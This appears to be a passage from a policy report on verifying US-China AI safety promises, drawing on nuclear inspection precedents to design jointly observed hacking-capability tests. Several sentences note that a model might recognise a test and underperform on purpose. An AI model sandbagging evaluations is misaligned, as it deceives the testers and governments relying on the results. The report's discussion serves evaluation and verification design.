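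Instruments so close to a bomb might have revealed its design, so the equipment had to block signals carrying that information. A verification protocol in June 1990 let the host pick one of two identical sets of the visitors' equipment for use and examine the other, which made it harder to hide a spying device. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

The experiment is encouraging because both sides measured the same event under the same laws of physics, so neither had to trust the other's scientists. AI evaluators have nothing as firm to rely on. A hacking score depends on the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, and no formula converts it into the damage the model could do. Unlike a bomb, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

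The calibration problem does carry over to AI testing. American and Chinese testers could get different scores from the same model, as two seismologists could estimate different yields from the same seismic magnitude, and each could suspect the other of cheating. If both teams first tested one published model side by side, they would learn how much of a later disagreement came from their methods. A limit on computing is closer to the nuclear case, because it involves physical quantities such as the number of chips and the electricity they use. But each nuclear test took months to prepare and happened at a known site, while a developer can start a training run in any suitable data centre without outsiders noticing.

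### Inspectors from the neighbouring country

Argentina and Brazil were regional rivals that had each secretly developed ways to enrich uranium, which can fuel a reactor or, at high enough purity, a bomb. Argentina announced this in 1983 and Brazil in 1987. After both countries returned to civilian rule, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear plants, and in July 1991 the two governments signed a treaty that limited both programmes to peaceful uses.

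The treaty created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC, which has its headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Argentine inspectors check Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors check Argentine ones. Most of them work for nuclear bodies at home, and the agency borrows them for inspections. One of its two top officials comes from each country, and they take turns in the senior post. A typical check has five steps:

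1. The plant's operator records all the nuclear material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the national authority passes the records to the agency.
2. The agency sends inspectors from the other country.
3. The inspectors compare the records with the stock, weigh or measure a selection of items, take samples, and check the seals and cameras that guard the material between visits.
4. The agency works out whether anything is missing.
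5. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, checks the same plants, often on the same visits, and draws its own conclusion.

The calculation in step 4 is simple bookkeeping:

$$\text{missing} = \text{opening stock} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium, receives 150 and ships 120. It should have 430 left. If the inspectors find 429.2, the missing 0.8 kilograms might be measurement error or theft, and the agency has to judge whether the gap is larger than its instruments' margin of error.

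This method lets a country keep some secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. The two sides agreed on a procedure that hid much of the machinery but let inspectors verify the material going in and out. An inspector could similarly check a developer's computing without seeing the model, by comparing the chips and electricity used with the declared training runs.

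The inspectors have access under a treaty, whereas the British AI institute depends on goodwill for access to unreleased American models. If one country seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or leave it and must notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States.

Each country also stood to gain from a favourable finding about the other, since neither wanted to pay for an arms race and both wanted foreign governments to stop suspecting them. American and Chinese AI developers have less reason to hope the other side passes, because an adverse finding would free them to go faster. The IAEA also gives outsiders a second opinion that is independent of both neighbours, and AI has no equivalent.

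Nuclear inspectors can detect that uranium has been removed from a store because the store then holds less of it. This bookkeeping does not work for model weights, because copying a model leaves the original file unchanged. An inspector who counted the files on the developer's declared servers would find nothing missing.

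## Arrangements that two governments could use

A treaty between Argentina and Brazil obliged each to admit the other's nuclear inspectors. The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither agreement gives anyone a right to inspect a developer.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

The current talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards promised to "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping models away from non-state actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the two leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Beijing presented this as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington at first issued no statement. Asia Society took this difference as an early sign that the two bureaucracies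 were unequally prepared.

In September, the US and Chinese governments held the first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, at a round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, President Xi visited Washington, and the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House named it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange by November. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), still used the term "AI" but gave the same month.

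Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert. Even a well-run channel would not amount to attestation, because the government whose developer had the accident decides whether to send a warning, and nobody checks for warnings it withheld. An attestor could still use the channel to deliver an adverse finding privately, so the other government could ask questions before the accusation became public.

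The closest the talks have come to attestation is a remark in Bessent's November 10 speech. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary of the dialogue did not list that topic, according to EconoTimes.

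It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. In October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible department without naming it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. By November 17 the governments had announced no date. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks, but it mentions neither the military agreement nor the testing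 of models.

No public account of a separate session of the dialogue had appeared by early December. Officials may have met privately, the leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange, or the session may have been delayed. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Experts without authority, authorities without experts

Asia Society's "expertise-authority gap" would complicate even a single test arranged by two governments. Its briefing divides the work into five functions: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political approval. No American agency performs all five. For Chinese observers to watch a test of one American model, CAISSI would have to run the test, the Commerce Department's export-control office would have to license what the observers saw, and the Treasury would have to negotiate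 terms for the White House to approve. Asia Society also expects the NSA to insist on a large role, but doubts that an intelligence agency belongs in the opening rounds.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the talks because they grew out of the trade negotiations. The Treasury has little experience with AI, and his staff is small. CAISI has the testers, but Asia Society considers it an awkward diplomatic partner because CAISI's assessments of Chinese companies have sometimes become political.

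China would also have to combine the powers of several bodies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test models, the Cyberspace Administration can compel companies, and the commerce ministry has held the only confirmed session of the dialogue. CnAISDA, which represents the country at international meetings, has no testing power of its own.

Analysts disagree about which kind of official was missing from the 2024 talks in Geneva. Asia Society blames generalist diplomats and White House staff on both sides. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, say the American delegation were technical experts who faced political officials, so the conversation drifted to trade. They worried that this could happen again because of rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership. Both accounts support sending testers and senior officials together.

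### How much to ask of the talks

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practice, without bargaining or discussion of access to American models. They favor the "parallel" action recommended by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each government adopts the safeguards it thinks wise and tells the other what it has learned, without making its own restraint conditional on the other's. Their precedent is the statement that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024 about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated when to announce it, but each had its own reasons for the policy.

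Others would go further. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain AI development in China and, to a lesser extent, in America. The industry analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines on issues like AI-enabled hacking and model theft.

The modest view has held up well as a forecast. Six months after the Beijing summit, the governments had announced nothing more demanding than an exchange of practices. But parallel action gives an attestor no role, because an American developer that would keep its safeguards whatever its Chinese competitor did doesn't need anyone to vouch for that competitor. The developers in the hacking example do need someone to vouch for their rivals, because each fears losing the market to a rival that cheats. Sheehan's approach suits dangers that each side would guard against anyway, but it doesn't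 help with promises that a company would keep only if its rival did too.

Chinese scholars have asked for more than an exchange of methods. In Venice in 2024, Andrew Yao, who later argued for reproducible tests at the July meeting in Shanghai, joined other Chinese and Western scientists in calling for research into techniques that would let states check safety claims made by developers in other countries. An attestor would need such techniques.

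The governments also disagree about who should oversee AI. A Chinese spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with the bilateral dialogue alongside it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. For now, this disagreement rules out an international inspectorate like the one that gives outsiders an independent assessment of nuclear plants. The remaining options are arrangements that the two governments could make between themselves or with one other country.

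Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years to produce technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. It suggests that nuclear and biological weapons may be the easiest topics to start with, because neither government wants third parties to gain those abilities. Hacking is a harder topic, since Washington accuses Beijing of attacking American infrastructure and each side would suspect the other of looking for weapons.

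### What the allied institutes have practised

Allied institutes have already run tests together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not a member, which MacCarthy and Schonander regret.

In the network's pilot exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, multilingual ability and its tendency to invent facts that were not in a document it was given. Singapore led a second exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages. These included Mandarin and Cantonese, but no Chinese institute took part. The testers found that safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English and that people had to check the programs that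 scored the answers. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaked information, and Britain led the work on hacking.

These exercises were meant to compare methods, and none judged a company. Their most useful lesson for rivals is that careful teams can get different scores from the same model because of small choices, such as how a prompt is worded or how many attempts an agent gets. Allies treat such differences as a technical problem, but rivals might suspect cheating. American and Chinese teams would therefore need a joint trial on a published model first.

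### Four ways to divide the work

The two governments could arrange attestation in four ways. Under *mutual acceptance*, each home institute vouches for its own developers and the other side accepts its word. Under *cross-inspection*, each institute inspects the other country's developers. Under *observed testing*, each institute runs an agreed set of tests at home while observers from the other side watch. Under *British mediation*, UK AISI examines developers on both sides.

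| Arrangement | Who must trust whom | Secrets exposed | Cost | How it fails | How the failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual acceptance | Each relying party trusts the rival government | Almost none | Low | A home institute clears a company that cheated | Through an accident or a leak, or never |
| Cross-inspection | Each developer trusts the rival's inspectors | Model weights, methods, defences, plans | Very high | Inspectors spy or accuse falsely, or hosts obstruct them | Obstruction shows at once, but a stolen copy may never show |
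| Observed testing | Both sides trust the procedure | Test tasks, scores, some of the model's working | Moderate to high | The host presents a weaker model than the company sells | The released model's fingerprint, answers or scores differ |
| British mediation | Each side trusts Britain to keep its secrets from the other | Whatever British examiners see | Moderate for the rivals, heavy for Britain | Britain shares secrets or spares an ally, or Washington cuts off access | A loss of access shows within weeks, but the other failures may stay hidden |

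Mutual acceptance is the only arrangement that could start almost immediately, since no inspector crosses a border. Its weakness is the leniency of home institutes. The governments could reduce that weakness by letting the relying party pick some attestations for a full observed test. Suppose it may pick one release in five at random, after the home institute has vouched for the company, and the observed test always exposes a false statement. A company that cheated on five releases in a row would escape with probability

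$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

so the relying party would catch it about two times in three, at a fifth of the cost of observing every release. This works only if the company can't guess which releases the rival will pick.

Cross-inspection would produce the most believable favourable findings, but the developer would have to admit people who may work with its rival's spies. An inspector who writes down the wrong detail could be arrested for espionage, so a treaty would have to give inspectors something like diplomatic immunity. Some former US officials see the flow of information as a benefit, arguing in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) that even safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument might win votes in Congress for inspections, but it would also give Beijing a reason to refuse them. Cross-inspection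 seems more realistic for records that the host can prepare in advance, such as computing totals, than for unreleased models.

British mediation depends on how each side regards Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, which dates from the 1940s. Washington would see the alliance as a strong argument in favour, because British examiners can hold clearances equivalent to American ones and already handle American secrets, and Britain would lose a partnership it values highly if there were a leak. The alliance nearly disqualifies Britain in Beijing's view. Chinese officials would assume that anything a British examiner learned in Hangzhou would reach the NSA, and an examiner who learned something damaging from American intelligence could not tell Beijing without American permission.

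Because Britain is an American ally, Beijing would gain little confidence if UK AISI cleared an American developer, but it would take a British accusation against one very seriously. Washington would probably believe the British whether they cleared a Chinese developer or accused it. The larger obstacle there is access, since Chinese developers have less reason to admit British examiners than Huawei had. Washington also showed in September that it could interrupt British testing with a request. An interruption during a pact would leave Beijing without its attestor just when American officials had something they wanted to control.

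Pairing Britain with a country closer to China, such as Singapore, might help. Singapore belongs to the institutes' network and has worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. If Britain and Singapore each examined the developer and reported separately, Beijing would not have to rely on an American ally alone. But Singapore would need the same access as Britain, and American officials might refuse to license that access.

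Observed testing works well for checking promises about a model's abilities, because neither side has to trust the other's testers, but it is expensive. Suppose each country's developers release six covered models a year, each test takes five weeks, and each government supplies 12 testers at home and eight observers abroad. Each government would then need 600 person-weeks a year, or about 12 full-time staff. At $300,000 per person, including travel and overheads, the staff would cost nearly $4 million a year, compared with CAISSI's total budget of $10 million. Computing would be an additional cost.

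### Wording the hacking promise and choosing the tests

No government has published a procedure for observed testing between rivals. The illustration below uses the two developers' promise about hacking and invented numbers.

The promise needs to be worded so that a test can show whether it has been kept. The two governments might write, "The company will not give anyone outside its own staff a model that solves half or more of the agreed hacking tasks, unless the agreed safeguards screen every request." This covers favoured customers as well as the public. Models that the company uses only internally would need a separate promise.

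This wording creates a political problem that testers can't solve. A company that runs its own model can screen every request, but nobody can screen requests to an open-weight model that users have downloaded. Above the agreed level, an American company could therefore sell access behind its classifiers, while a Chinese company could not publish its weights. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would treat pressure on open models as a hidden way of holding back Chinese AI. The governments would have to resolve this before there was a promise to test. They might set the level so high that both would hesitate to publish such a model anyway, or make American companies wait before release too.

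Each institute then writes 300 test tasks, using simulated networks and programs with planted flaws. Using real, unfixed flaws would bring in classified material, so the observers would have to leave the room. Before any test, each side gives the other a cryptographic fingerprint of every task, so that neither side can change a task later without the other noticing.

The institutes choose the tasks at random, and only after the developer has handed over the model, so the developer can't train it on the answers. Each side picks a secret random number and gives the other a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which 100 tasks come from each side's pool. Neither can steer the draw, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. The 200 tasks can't be reused once both sides have seen them, so each pool lasts for three tests.

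Two hundred tasks give a fairly rough measurement. For a model whose true success rate is $p$, the usual margin of error on $n$ independent tasks is

$$\text{margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about seven percentage points when $p$ is one half and $n$ is 200. The governments would have to use 800 tasks to halve it. They could instead require safeguards from any model that solves 43% of the tasks. A model that truly solves half would then slip under the line only about one time in 40. The price is that some weaker models would need safeguards as well, and companies on both sides would object to that.

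Scoring the two halves separately gives some protection against coaching. An American company might have obtained the American institute's tasks in advance, but it is much less likely to have the Chinese ones. If the halves are equally hard, chance alone produces a gap of 14 points or more about one time in 20. A model that solved 60 of the home institute's tasks and 36 of the rival's would warrant investigation. To check that the halves are equally hard, both teams should first run the whole procedure on a published model such as GLM-5.2.

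### Proving which model the testers had

Suppose the first real test is of an unreleased American model. CAISSI runs the test at a secure site in the United States, and four Chinese observers attend. The US government has approved the observers and licensed in advance what they will see. They may watch every step and read the model's reasoning on a screen, but they may not touch the equipment or remove anything. A hostile observer would still learn how capable the model was a few weeks before customers did. Both sides accept that risk because American observers will learn the same about Chinese models.

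The developer's engineers first take a fingerprint of the model's weights file, using a program that both governments have checked. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights. The observers choose which of two identical computers to use, and each side may take the unused one apart afterwards, much as the nuclear inspectors did with their instruments.

The testers also need a helpful-only version of the model, which doesn't refuse requests. If the company supplied one, it would have a different fingerprint and might be a weaker model. The testers therefore copy the file they have fingerprinted and train the refusals out of the copy while the observers watch. This takes longer, but it ties the test result to the file the company intends to release. The model might still have learned to do badly when it recognises a test, and watching the testers would not reveal that.

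After release, a Chinese engineer can download an open-weight model and compute its fingerprint in minutes. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and each of the available checks has a gap:

- Observers could choose a server at random and watch an engineer take the fingerprint of the model running on it. They would be entering the company's most sensitive buildings, and they would have to trust the list of servers.
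- During the test, both teams could record the model's answers to a few hundred secret questions, with randomness switched off. The Chinese institute could later ask the public service the same questions. Small differences between machines can change an answer, so the teams must first measure how often the same model disagrees with itself.
- Some AI chips can produce a signed record of the software they have loaded. A Chinese party would then have to trust an American chipmaker's signature, and an American party would have to trust a Chinese one's.

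Companies often serve a compressed version of a model to save money, and compression changes the fingerprint, so the developer would have to register each version and let the testers check it. Versions for favoured customers would still be the hardest to find. If 2% of accounts secretly received an unscreened model, a Chinese institute that questioned the service through 50 randomly chosen accounts would have a 36% chance of missing all the accounts that received it. In practice, the institute couldn't choose accounts at random, and the favoured customers would be unlikely to let it use theirs.

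### The joint statement and a disputed score

The two institutes publish a joint statement on a date fixed before the test. It identifies the model by its fingerprint and gives the settings, the number of attempts, the score on each half of the tasks and whether the total reached 43%. It also lists what nobody examined. The institutes don't call the model safe, and they don't yet attest that the company kept its promise, because it hasn't released anything. They attest to that some months later, after the checks on the running service and its safeguards.

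Suppose the model solves 80 of the 200 tasks, or 40%, which is below the line. The Chinese observers object that 24 attempts ended because they ran out of time, and that a patient attacker would have let them continue. CAISSI reruns those 24 from the same file with twice the time, and the model solves nine. The total is now 89 tasks, or 44.5%, and the company must switch on its safeguards.

The American side can fairly complain that rerunning only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, and that a rival could keep asking for more time until any model reached the threshold. The agreement should fix the time limit beforehand. Both teams could use the published model to find how long an attempt must run before extra time stops helping, then apply that limit to everyone. If they had done this, the observers could object only that CAISSI had departed from the limit, which could be checked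 against the logs.

The logs won't resolve every dispute, so the agreement also has to specify whether the company may release without safeguards while a dispute is open. Requiring the safeguards to stay on does less damage, since a false objection costs the company some sales, while a false clearance could put a strong hacking tool on the market. Allowing release without them would also reward a cheating host for prolonging the dispute. Keeping them on does give a rival a reason to invent objections to slow a competitor down, so the agreement could limit each side to two objections a year and require a rerun within ten working days. If the institutes still disagree after the rerun, the statement gives both scores and both explanations, and each government decides what to do about its own developers.

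### Retesting after an update

A developer may change its model every few weeks, so the institutes cannot run a five-week test of every change. Under this procedure, the company reports the fingerprint of each new version, and the home institute runs a short check of 50 fresh tasks with one or two observers present. Fifty tasks give a margin of error of about 14 points, so the check can detect only a large jump in ability. The institutes compare the result with the last full test rather than the previous update, because otherwise a company could raise the model's ability by five points at a time without any single update looking suspicious.

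The testers repeat the full test if the short check shows a jump in the model's abilities or if the company has done more additional training than the agreement allows without a retest. Better hacking software or more time to work can also trigger a full retest, because either can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights. If the company changes only its classifiers, the testers try again to get past the safeguards but don't repeat the hacking tasks.

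The joint statement should also expire after six months, even if the company changes nothing. Outsiders keep finding better ways to use old models, so a score of 40% in March may understate what the same model can do in September. If an open-weight model scores higher in September, the company can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. The governments would need to agree beforehand to count such a result against the company's next release, but not as evidence that it broke its promise in March.
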